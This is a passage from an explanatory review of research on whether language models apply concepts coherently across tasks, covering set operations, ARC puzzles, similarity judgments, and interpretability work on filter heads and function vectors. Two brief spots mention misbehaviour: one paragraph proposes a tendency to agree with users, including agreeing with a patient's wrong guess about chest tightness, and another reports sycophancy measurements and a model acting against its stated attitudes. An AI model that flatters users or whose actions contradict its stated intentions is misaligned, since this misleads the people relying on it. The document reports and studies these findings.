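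The two studies also tested different concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues chose the 32 concepts in the earlier study, and GPT-4o's rate of disagreement ranged from 19 per cent for psychological biases to 44 per cent for game theory. In the later study the model named each concept itself, and results based on multiple-choice questions counted only if the model had answered the question correctly. This probably favoured concepts that GPT-4o handled well, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that GPT-4o's consistency depends on the concept and the form of the question, as the mixed-mechanism view predicts. However, researchers would need to run both tests on the same concepts to rule out a mere difference in scoring.

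### The consistency dilemma

Many AI systems now check their own work, but their corrections are hard to trust if they judge an answer by a different standard from the one they used to write it. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore tested whether more consistent models are also more reliable, using 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. In one case, a patient with heart disease described chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The mistake was to explore anxiety first and recommend emergency care only if symptoms got worse.

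The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizure management. For each model and concept they measured three things: the share of known mistakes that the model repeated (Y), its accuracy on medical exam questions (A) and its consistency (C). They then fitted this equation to 440 pairs of model and concept:

expected Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C))

A positive β₂ means that greater consistency goes with more mistakes. The estimate was 1.116, so for a given exam accuracy, a 0.1 rise in the consistency score multiplied the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.12. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma.

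Models that were more consistent overall tended to repeat more mistakes, but an individual model did not repeat more mistakes on the concepts it used most consistently. When the researchers allowed for general differences between models, β₂ fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence for the dilemma therefore comes from comparing models that differ in many other ways, and the 440 pairs cover only nine models because Gemini 3 was unavailable for this part.

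Coherent but mistaken concepts probably don't explain the medical mistakes. A model with a firm but wrong idea of when chest pain is urgent would give bad advice every time and approve it every time. But if such misconceptions caused the mistakes, a model should make more mistakes on the concepts it uses most consistently, and the medical study found no such link. Models do make consistent errors in other tests. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, shows that models repeat some wrong answers when asked a question several times, and that these repeated errors do not become much rarer as models grow, while inconsistent errors do.

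Mancoridis and Hitzig look for an explanation in the test of incomplete reasoning. When they left this test out, β₂ fell from 1.116 to 0.617 and was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similarities within each model. They note that many triage mistakes are also advice that points in the right direction but omits something important. But this is hard to use as an explanation, because the test counts a model as inconsistent when it accepts its own incomplete reasoning. Overlooking omissions should therefore lower a model's consistency score, not raise it.

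A general tendency to agree fits the pattern better. It would raise a model's score on ten of the 12 tests, and it might also lead the model to accept a patient's suggestion that chest tightness is only anxiety. Because this tendency is a trait of the whole model, it could produce a link when models are compared but not when concepts are compared. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the dilemma provides little evidence about coherent concepts, because some of what the researchers measured as consistency would be a habit of saying "yes".

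## Does a concept carry over from one task to another?

Researchers can give a model several tasks that depend on the same concept but need different kinds of answer, and then compare what the answers imply. Using different kinds of answer keeps a tendency to say "yes" from being mistaken for consistency. Suppose a model lists almost the same features for a tortoise and a turtle. If it uses one concept for all its answers, it should also rate the two as very similar, and it should pick the turtle when asked whether a turtle or a cobra is more like a tortoise. If it handles each task separately, its answers may conflict, even if each looks sensible by itself.

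### Three ways of measuring similarity

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave this test to GPT-3 and, for comparison, to people. They chose 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians and measured how similar the 30 things were, using three techniques from psychology:

- Features: list the features of each thing, then judge for every feature whether each of the 30 things has it. Things that share many features count as similar.
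- Triplets: say which of two words is closer in meaning to a third.
- Ratings: rate the similarity of each of the 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7.

For each task, the researchers turned the answers into a three-dimensional map with similar things close together. They calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map matched the variation on another. A score of 1 means two maps have the same arrangement.

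| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | under 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | under 0.5 |

The human maps agreed closely even though the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. Asking models to reason step by step made their maps more like the human ones but made only some models more consistent across tasks.

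GPT-3 had most of its trouble with the ratings. Its feature map captured between 78 and 89 per cent of the variation in the three human maps, while its rating map captured only 14 to 51 per cent. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) notes that people differ in how they use a numerical scale, which is one reason researchers have turned to triplets. Suresh and colleagues could even out these differences by combining ten people's ratings, but GPT-3 was a single rater. Its ratings may therefore have been poor because it used the scale badly, not because its concepts changed between tasks.

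The human scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the test was coarse. In about 52 per cent of random triplets, only one option belongs to the same broad group as the target, so people can choose just by telling tools from reptiles. In another 26 per cent, both options come from the other group, as when people judge whether an anvil is more similar to a caiman or a tortoise. If someone always chose the word from the target's own group, and tossed a coin when that didn't help, about 76 per cent of their choices could be predicted. The human map predicted 75 per cent of the choices set aside to test it, and GPT-3's map predicted 78 per cent. The triplet maps may therefore contain little beyond the split between tools and reptiles. Different people also did the different tasks, so the results show that groups of people agree, which is easier than one person being consistent.

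*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the study as showing that a model's conceptual structure depends on the task, but the study tested GPT-3, which is now very old. Xu and colleagues found stable similarities in LLaMA3-70B, but they used a single task with different worked examples, so their result doesn't show whether the similarities would stay stable across tasks.

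The closest evidence from newer models concerns attitudes. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers about their attitudes and intentions with their behaviour in later tests. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and overall agreement matched that of people. But the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers indicated. Because the questions and tests came in the same session, some models may have matched their behaviour to answers they had just given. Even so, the results show that a language model's answers can agree across different tasks.

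### From membership to union and intersection

Sets allow a stricter test because logic determines exactly how the answers to different tasks should be related. The basic set operations are all defined in terms of membership. In the examples below, A = {Hearts, Clubs} and B = {Clubs, Spades}.

| Operation | An element belongs if it is | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | in A or in B | {Hearts, Clubs, Spades} | 89% |
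| Intersection | in A and in B | {Clubs} | 71% |
| Difference | in A and not in B | {Hearts} | 73% |
| Symmetric difference | in exactly one of them | {Hearts, Spades} | 65% |

The accuracy figures come from Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SetLexSem Challenge*, who tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. They varied the operation, the size of the sets, the length of the elements, whether the elements were words or numbers, and the wording of the prompt. They tested each combination on 50 different pairs of sets. Because none of these changes alters what an operation means, they argue that a system that understands sets should be equally accurate in every combination.

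Accuracy fell from 90 per cent with two elements in each set to 81 per cent with four, 70 per cent with eight and 54 per cent with 16. This decline need not mean that the concept breaks down with larger sets. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, as it did with the lists of examples, so a constant 95 or 96 per cent chance of handling each element correctly would produce almost exactly the same results.

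Akhbari and colleagues also made "deceptive" sets to test whether the words' meanings interfered. They took words from two categories, such as mammals and vehicles, and tested Claude Haiku in three conditions. In the first, each set contained words from one category. In the second, they swapped half the words between the sets, so that both sets contained both categories. In the third, the words were randomly selected.

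| Operation | One category per set | Random words | Categories mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| Intersection | 91% | 87% | 50% |
| Difference | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| Symmetric difference | 89% | 75% | 66% |

Mixing the categories put closely related words in opposite sets, and the model sometimes treated them as the same element. When it had to remove the members of {abaca, marijuana} from {ganja, kenaf}, it removed "ganja". That is reasonable if the elements are plants and not words, since ganja is marijuana. But in another case it left out "catamaran" because the other set contained "trimaran", which is a different boat. This is semantic leakage in a new task, and it happened even though the prompts told the model to think step by step.

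The errors also provide a test of coherence that Akhbari and colleagues don't carry out. If sets A and B have no words in common, a model that wrongly matches "ganja" in one with "marijuana" in the other should add a word to their intersection, which should be empty, and remove a word from the difference A minus B, which should be all of A. It should therefore get the two operations wrong about equally often. In the error tables of *SetLexSem Challenge*, however, the model got 31 per cent of intersections of deceptive sets wrong and only 10 per cent of differences. It did not match words consistently across the two operations.

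The model may have used different procedures for the two operations, or asking what two sets share may have led it to expect a shared element. The results for sets of numbers support the second explanation. The model got about 99 per cent of the intersections right when they contained at least one number, but only about 60 per cent when they were empty, and its usual mistake was to offer a common element when there were none. Telling it that the answer could be an empty set made little difference to its average accuracy. A general method that competes with an expectation about the answer fits the mixed-mechanism view, though a defender of the coherent-core view could call the expectation an obstacle to applying the concept.

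*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simpler pair of tasks. The models were given a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They had to judge whether particular words satisfied the rule and, separately, write out all the words that did. Anyone who can judge each word can produce the list by going through the words in turn. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which combines the share of the correct words that a model finds with the share of its chosen words that are correct. A perfect answer scores 1.

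As Qwen2.5 models increased in size from three billion to 72 billion parameters, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the gap hardly narrowed. When the researchers asked the same models to write the rule as a short program, the programs scored about 0.99. The prompt stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code, but they clearly had a usable version of it and failed to apply it to the whole list.

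The scoring may exaggerate the gap. According to the paper, the judging questions pair each correct word with an incorrect one, so a program that always said "yes" would score 0.67. A program that listed all 15 words would score lower whenever fewer than half of them were correct. Some failures were also errors in writing out an answer, as 42 per cent of what the smallest model wrote was not on the list.

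These models had to answer without reasoning. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. The model seems to use one rule for both tasks once it can work through the cases, as with the puzzles about people standing in a line. The study does not show whether reasoning would also remove the discrepancy between intersection and difference.

### One rule, ten grids

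Models have read the definitions of set operations many times. Puzzles with new rules test whether a model can carry over something it has only just worked out. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids and what each one turns into. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

*ConceptARC at Scale* uses puzzles of this kind. Its collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts. Eight of the concepts are relations that determine which objects a rule affects, such as "inside and outside", and the other eight are actions, such as "count" or "copy". Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and an independent annotator who saw the puzzles without their labels chose the intended concept 96.75 per cent of the time.

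Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.48 per cent of test grids correct. It got 83 per cent of the grids right for "center" and 73 per cent for "above and below", but only 36 per cent for "same and different" and 33 per cent for "count". The low score for "count" may be because the rules display the count as coloured stripes on top of the original grid, which is an unusual way to show a number.

The model was also inconsistent within puzzles. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.21 per cent of puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. In about 70 per cent of puzzles, it therefore got some grids right and others wrong, although the same rule applied to all of them. It would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of puzzles if it had either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely, and in only about 1 per cent if it had had the same, independent chance of success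 on every grid.

A single wrong cell makes a grid wrong, and a model that knew the rule but got one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. A model may also fail because its rule is only partly right, and an experiment with VARC, a small network trained only on these puzzles, suggests that this is common. VARC solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3 per cent when given 24. With 24 examples, it got 77.4 per cent of individual grids right, and its correct grids were concentrated in the same puzzles much more than Qwen's were, as we would expect if the extra examples had ruled out the partly right rules.

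The model could understand "inside" and still choose the wrong rule about what happens to the objects inside. A score of 23 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it lacks the concept in the 77 per cent of puzzles it failed.

### Missing concepts or different ones?

The researchers also examined how the models represented the puzzles internally. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the third example and averaged them over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. Then they calculated how often a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same label than to those of one with a different label. Chance would give 50 per cent.

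In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with a similar layout were closest together. In later layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects, came closer. Where this effect was strongest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73.4 per cent of the time. The equivalent figures were 64.5 per cent for the benchmark concept and 57.7 per cent for the way of selecting objects. Appearance doesn't explain the result for operations, because the figure was still 71.6 per cent among puzzles that looked alike.

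Qwen3.5-27B was slightly more accurate on the eight concepts about relations (66 per cent) than on the eight about operations (61 per cent). It must have had some way of identifying the objects inside a shape, even though its activations did not group the puzzles on that basis. The grouping is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has concepts of moving and recolouring but none of inside and outside.

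The benchmark's categories are also only one way of dividing up the puzzles. A puzzle that recolours the objects inside a box involves both a relation (being inside) and an operation (recolouring), and the benchmark's designers could have put it in either category. It makes sense for a system that has to draw the resulting grid to give more weight to the operation. VARC seems to group puzzles by operation first and relation second. Puzzles that extend the edges of objects form one cluster, which then splits into smaller groups for objects inside or outside a region and above or below another object. People might sort the puzzles by operation too, but the researchers did not ask them to.

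The internal evidence therefore suggests that the model organises the puzzles differently rather than lacking the concept. This evidence is limited because the researchers measured activations at only one point in the prompt and did not alter them to see whether the model's answers changed. The grouping may be visible to someone examining the activations but play little part in how the model solves the puzzles.

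### Stronger models and five uses of one rule

All the models tested on ConceptARC-100 have publicly available weights, which the researchers preferred so that others could reproduce their results. For stronger commercial models, the nearest evidence is from *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which took 400 puzzles from the original ARC training set and tested five uses of each puzzle's rule in separate conversations. The model had to write a program that applies the rule, decide which of five pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

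| Model | Ordinary test | Hardest of the five tasks | All five tasks | All five if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 76% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 47% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 64% | 39% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 38% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 42% | 21% | 8% |

If the same understanding of the rule determined success on all five tasks, a model that passed the hardest task would also pass the others, and the fourth column would match the third. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, the fourth column would match the last. The results fall between these two cases, about a fifth to a half of the way up from the last column to the third. Even this much agreement could arise without a shared concept, because some puzzles are easier than others on every task.

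However, models also fail when they repeat the same task. Beger and colleagues chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and ran every task ten more times. The model failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when it tried all five tasks once each, and in 20.2 per cent when it tried a single task five times. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without any change of task. Excluding the task of creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. This suggests that the model applies one rule unreliably rather than using a separate version of the rule for each task, at least on puzzles it had already solved.

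Beger and colleagues see stronger evidence of incoherence when they compare a model's program with its other answers. The two agreed 99.1 per cent of the time when both were correct, but only 21.1 per cent of the time when the program was correct and the other answer was wrong. The second figure is hard to use as evidence, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often a model made a mistake after writing a correct program. From the paper's counts, this happened in 7 per cent of judgements about pairs of grids, 10 per cent of attempts to work backwards and 16 per cent of new pairs. So the models sometimes broke a rule they could state exactly, but much less often than the comparison of 99 with 21 suggests.

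The models had probably seen many of these puzzles in training. On 50 new ones, they passed the ordinary test 17 to 64 per cent of the time and all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Even when they wrote a correct program, they misjudged 19 per cent of pairs, and 40 per cent of the new pairs they created were wrong, though these figures come from few cases. A rule carried over less well when it was unfamiliar. The researchers used low reasoning settings for most of the tests, and reasoning affects the results. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 38 per cent of the original puzzles with reasoning and 22 per cent without it. The researchers gave the five tasks only to models, so we don't know how many people who solve a puzzle would pass all of them.

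### Consistency across related facts

Knowledge about the world can be consistent or inconsistent across tasks in the same way. A model that represents a city as farther north than it is should give too high a latitude for it and wrongly rank it north of some other cities. If the errors match, the model has a coherent but mistaken picture, like the person with the wrong syllable count for haiku.

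Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for such matching errors in GPT-4o. The model made the same mistakes when they changed a question's phrasing or language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different questions that depended on the same information. The repeated mistakes are hard to explain as random slips. Together, the results suggest that GPT-4o had a settled way of answering each kind of question but did not always rely on the same understanding of the facts across kinds. This supports the fragmentation view more directly than most of the puzzle results do, although the harder questions may also have needed extra steps that introduced new errors.

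If it is plausible that a dog eats meat, it must be plausible that some animal eats meat. In the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that systems based on language models judged the plausibility of events inconsistently when the wording became more general or more specific. Those experiments date from 2021 and used RoBERTa, a much earlier language model, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Sommer and Lombrozo found that people, too, can hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

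A model could give inconsistent answers about the same fact because it uses separate mechanisms for different tasks. *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic researchers found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If this is typical, a model could reliably get a fact right in one task and still get it wrong in another.

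## Is there one mechanism inside the model?

Researchers can study a model's mechanisms more closely with lists than with single facts, because they can keep the list the same, change the question and see which parts of the model respond. They have found a general mechanism for searching lists that works across languages and layouts, but the same model relies mainly on a different mechanism when the question comes before the list.

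### How a model finds the fruit in a list

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied Llama-3.3-70B, the model that gave two different answers about East. They gave it lists such as "bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen", then asked it to find the fruit. When the model had to answer, certain attention heads in its middle layers focused on "peach".

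An attention head chooses where to look by matching lists of numbers. At the current position it computes a query, which represents what to look for. At each earlier position it computes a key, which represents what is there. It then scores each key by multiplying it with the query, number by number, and adding up the results (written q·k). The share of attention that goes to position i is:

exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

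Here d is the length of the query. The head copies most of its information from the positions with the best match. If the query in these heads amounts to "is this a fruit?", it should still find fruit when researchers move it to another list. They can test this with activation patching:

1. Run the model on cherry, knife, pen and ambulance, ask for the fruit, and save the queries of the chosen heads at the end of the prompt.
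2. Run it on binder, peach, watch, scooter and phone, and ask for the vehicle. It answers "scooter".
3. Run the second prompt again with the saved queries in place of the new ones. If they carry the condition "is a fruit", the answer should change to "peach".

The causality score is the share of cases in which patching makes the model rank the target item above everything else on the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that patching one head was rarely enough, because other heads counteracted the change. They therefore used an automatic search to find a small group of heads that could change the answer together. The search selected 79, fewer than 2 per cent of the model's heads. They named them filter heads, after the programming operation that keeps only the items in a collection that meet a condition.

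| What the model had to find | Causality score |
|---|---|
| An object of a given category, such as a fruit | 0.863 |
| A person with a given profession | 0.836 |
| A landmark in a given country | 0.576 |
| A person of a given nationality | 0.504 |
| A word that rhymes with another | 0.041 |

A score of 0.863 means that the patch worked in about 442 of 512 cases, whereas patching 79 random heads never worked. The search used only object categories, so the score for professions shows that the same heads also handle a different kind of condition. The scores for landmarks and nationalities rose by about 0.1 when the prompt first told the model to recall where the landmarks or people were from, so the heads seem to depend on that information already being present at each item.

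The saved query might have held the answer "cherry" instead of the condition "fruit", since a peach resembles a cherry more than it resembles a watch. To check, the researchers saved queries from prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none. The score was still 0.80. They also added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle". In 65 per cent of cases, the sum picked out whichever item was a fruit or a vehicle, as a union of the two sets would.

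However, the query carries some information about position along with the condition. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the answer to the original question. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging queries from prompts that had the answer in different places, which raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.10. This position information could be one way for the order of a list to affect an answer that should not depend on it.

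The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from tests across languages. In Google's Gemma-27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. All 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85, and a query from English worked slightly better in Thai (0.852) than in another English prompt (0.824). If the model used a separate mechanism for each language, queries should not transfer this well. Changing a single line of items into a bulleted list also made little difference.

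Moving a mechanism to a new prompt is a demanding test of whether it is reusable. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to heads that matter for simple calculations in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. One model needed a group of five heads to add and subtract clock times. Restoring the most important head's normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removal. But moving the five heads' activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. It raised the score of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, whereas activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The heads carried general context instead of an instruction to add. None of the heads in this part of the study, which covered about half the planned combinations of model and task,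 passed the test cleanly. The filter heads do pass a version of it, so they are better evidence of a reusable mechanism than heads that are only important to a calculation.

### Which tasks need the filter heads

To test whether the model depends on filter heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked them from reading the list at the end of the prompt. For each of six tasks, they repeated the search and blocked the heads it found. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent.

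| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy afterwards | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose its letter from labelled options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a matching item | 21 | 98.61% | 99.2% |

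Performance on the selection tasks drops sharply when these heads are removed. With labelled options it falls below chance, so the removal may also have disrupted how the model writes its answer. Performance drops much less on counting and hardly at all on the yes-or-no task.

The yes-or-no task is the closest of the six to set membership. A typical question is whether a list of a refrigerator, a museum, a notebook, a toaster and a juicer includes a kitchen appliance. The model seems to use a method that the researchers have not identified, rather than the expected one of looking for an appliance and saying "yes" if it finds one. Even the 21 heads that the search selected for this task had little influence on the model's answers when patched.

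This is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The 98.61 per cent shows that the model can do without those 21 heads, but the researchers do not report how it does on the yes-or-no task without the 79 heads it needs for naming items. Backup heads may also have taken over. Still, the model's accuracy with no heads removed fits the idea of separate methods. It named the matching item correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, but correctly judged whether there was a match only 91.0 per cent of the time. This gap may also be due to absence being harder to establish, since every list in the naming task contained a match.

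### A different route when the question comes first

In all these experiments the question followed the list, so the model processed each item before it had seen the question. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in the activations at that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this stored result a flag. At the end of the prompt, the model then only has to find the flagged item.

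To test this, they erased the flags by replacing the activations for every item on the list with those the same word produces in neutral text, with no question. Without this change, the model scores 99.32 per cent whether the question comes before or after the list. With it, accuracy fell to 46.09 per cent when the question came first, but only to 96.06 per cent when it came last, because there were no flags to erase.

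In a further experiment, they planted a flag on the wrong item. They replaced its activations with those from a run in which it was the right answer to a different question, and replaced every other item's activations with those from runs in which that item was a wrong answer. They also replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a third question. When they made these changes in an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the flagged item, even though that item answered neither the question in the prompt nor the third question. When the question came last, planting a flag had almost no effect.

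The filter heads stay active when the question comes first. Queries saved from such prompts still redirected the model in about 40 per cent of cases when the researchers moved them to prompts with the question last. Both mechanisms appear to operate together, and the order of the prompt determines which one dominates. The mixed-mechanism view predicts this, but average accuracy does not reveal it.

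Flags may also explain part of the set-membership results. Some models did better with the list first and others with the word first, and their errors were somewhat more similar between English prompts that used the same order. Two routes that make different errors would produce this pattern. No one appears to have tested this explanation, and Hergert and colleagues leave studying the models' internals to future work. A test would require repeating the flag experiments on membership questions, because the existing ones asked the model to name an item.

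### From categories to literal membership

Finding a fruit also differs from finding the word "apple", because a model has to use the items' meanings to find a fruit but ignore them to answer a literal membership question. The filter heads are poorly suited to ignoring meaning. They scored only 0.041 on rhymes, and they did not focus on the right items in examples that involved counting letters or alphabetical order. If a mechanism that looks for related meanings also influences answers to membership questions, it could cause the semantic leakage that makes some models accept Diamonds more readily than East. That link is speculative, because nobody has traced it inside a model.

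Some heads in older models come closer to literal membership. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads that respond when a word has appeared before. The main test used 100 sets of three sentences. One sentence repeated a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", one replaced the second occurrence with a synonym such as "physician", and one had no repetition.

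Three of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, responded strongly to repetition. They gave 45 to 48 per cent of their attention from the second "doctor" to the first, compared with less than 1 per cent in sentences without repetition. Their responses to the synonym "physician" were 1, 8 and 29 per cent as strong as their responses to an exact repeat. Two heads remained precise in texts with 180 different words, responding to no more than 4 per cent of new words. The head most responsive to synonyms responded to 63 per cent of new words after five different words and 97 per cent after 20.

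Balogh compares these heads to a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set that never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member. If the filter has m bits, holds n items and uses k functions to assign items to bits, its rate of false acceptance is approximately:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The formula fits the least precise head almost perfectly, with m about 5 and k about 0.86. This is weak evidence, because three of the five measurements were at 100 per cent, leaving only two informative points to fit two adjustable numbers. A real Bloom filter also needs a whole number of hash functions, so k cannot be 0.86. The other two heads do not follow the formula at all.

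The comparison with membership does not depend on the formula, however. Answering "is East in this list?" requires something close to a precise repeat detector, and a head that also responds to synonyms would be a likely source of leakage. The same detector could also produce different errors depending on the order, because it can respond at the word in the question if the list comes first, but has to respond at an item in the list if the question comes first. But Balogh measured where heads direct their attention and did not ask GPT-2 any membership questions. Removing the heads also affected how the model processed new words, so they do more than detect repetition.

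### Codes that drive answers and codes that stay the same

Filter heads carry a condition from one list to another. In related work, researchers have studied whether a model has one internal code for a relation such as "opposite", whatever the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found two kinds of code, only one of which stays the same across formats.

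They used seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms, categories and past tenses. For each concept, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats, for a total of 1,050: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Every prompt contained a few worked examples, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", followed by a new word for the model to pair in the same way.

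A function vector is the combined output of the heads that do most to produce the right answer. For opposites, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Record the average output of each head on prompts with correct examples.
2. Spoil the examples by pairing unrelated words, such as "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", and ask for the opposite of "clean".
3. Insert one head's recorded output into this run and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
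4. Average the increase over all prompts and concepts, choose the heads with the largest averages, and add up their outputs.

For a single head and prompt, the effect in step 3 is:

effect = P("dirty" with the inserted output) − P("dirty" without it)

A concept vector comes from heads whose outputs are similar whenever the concept is the same. To find these heads, the researchers measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then made an ideal table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair, regardless of the prompts' formats. They ranked the heads by how well the measured similarities correlated with this table, and summed the outputs of the highest-ranking heads. The ranking doesn't consider whether a head affects the answer.

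Function vectors for a concept in open questions were nearly orthogonal to those for the same concept in multiple choice, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors clustered by question format, with an average similarity of 0.90 within a cluster, where 1 means the same direction. Concept vectors clustered mainly by concept. They retained some information about format, but the corresponding similarity was only 0.55.

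The two calculations also selected different heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads for function vectors and the top 20 for concept vectors had none in common. But the top 100 of each shared six heads, while two random selections of 100 from the model's 5,120 heads would share about two (100 × 100 ÷ 5,120). The overlap in the other three models was also higher than chance, by a factor of about three to seven.

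To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues added them to a model while it read an ambiguous prompt. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, and ended with the word "salty". Without an added vector, Llama-3.1-70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The next table shows which token's probability rose the most, in percentage points, when they added a vector for "opposite".

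| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector reproduced the format of the prompts it came from, so a vector from multiple-choice prompts pushed the model to open a bracket before an option letter. The concept vector encouraged an English opposite every time. When the test used Spanish opposites, concept vectors from English prompts encouraged the Spanish opposite, so they represent more than "opposite in English".

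Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors taken from the matching format, though, and they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples. They appear able to strengthen a concept that is already active, but not to start the task. A defender of the coherent-core view can therefore cite *Causality ≠ Invariance* as evidence of a stable code for the concept, while a defender of fragmentation can reply that a different, format-bound code has most of the effect on the model's answers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between a feature being readable from a model's activations and the model using that feature to produce an answer. Concept vectors are good evidence that a feature is readable, but much weaker evidence that the model uses it.

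The mechanisms behind the format-bound codes partly overlap. Three attention heads were among the ten most influential in all three formats, yet even these heads produced nearly orthogonal outputs for open questions and multiple choice. Some difference is expected, since the answer is a word in one format and a letter in the other. But function vectors still clustered by format when the answer was a word in both.

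Opiełka and colleagues also patched activity from one format into another, and found that the heads behind function vectors remained the most influential. The evidence is stronger for patching from multiple choice into open English questions, which raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points, than for the reverse, which raised it by at most 2. They don't establish how concept vectors and function vectors are related. The model might use concept vectors to recognise a task and function vectors to carry it out, or the concept vectors might belong to a backup mechanism that it rarely needs.

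The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found on open questions also worked on multiple-choice ones, with a causality score of at least 0.7. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two studies looked at different parts of a task. Only seven of the 79 filter heads were also among the 79 strongest function-vector heads, and removing those function-vector heads lowered accuracy at naming the fruit only to 88.3 per cent. A model may have a code for what to look for that works across question formats, and a separate code for how to answer that depends on the format.

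*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that on open-ended questions, concept vectors could represent the right concept even when the model answered incorrectly. We would expect this if the model had a coherent concept but sometimes failed to use it correctly. However, a model can recognise that a question asks for an opposite without knowing the opposite of a particular word.

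The same study found no stable code for "previous" and "next". Its prompts asked for the item before or after another in a familiar series, such as the days of the week, or before or after a star in a row of words or letters. The codes varied with the familiar series or the type of item. Yet in *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn Monday into Tuesday and also advance numbers and months, using features that recur in models of different designs and sizes. So a model can use one mechanism for "next" in several familiar series without extending it to everything a person would call next.

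### A score for fragmentation

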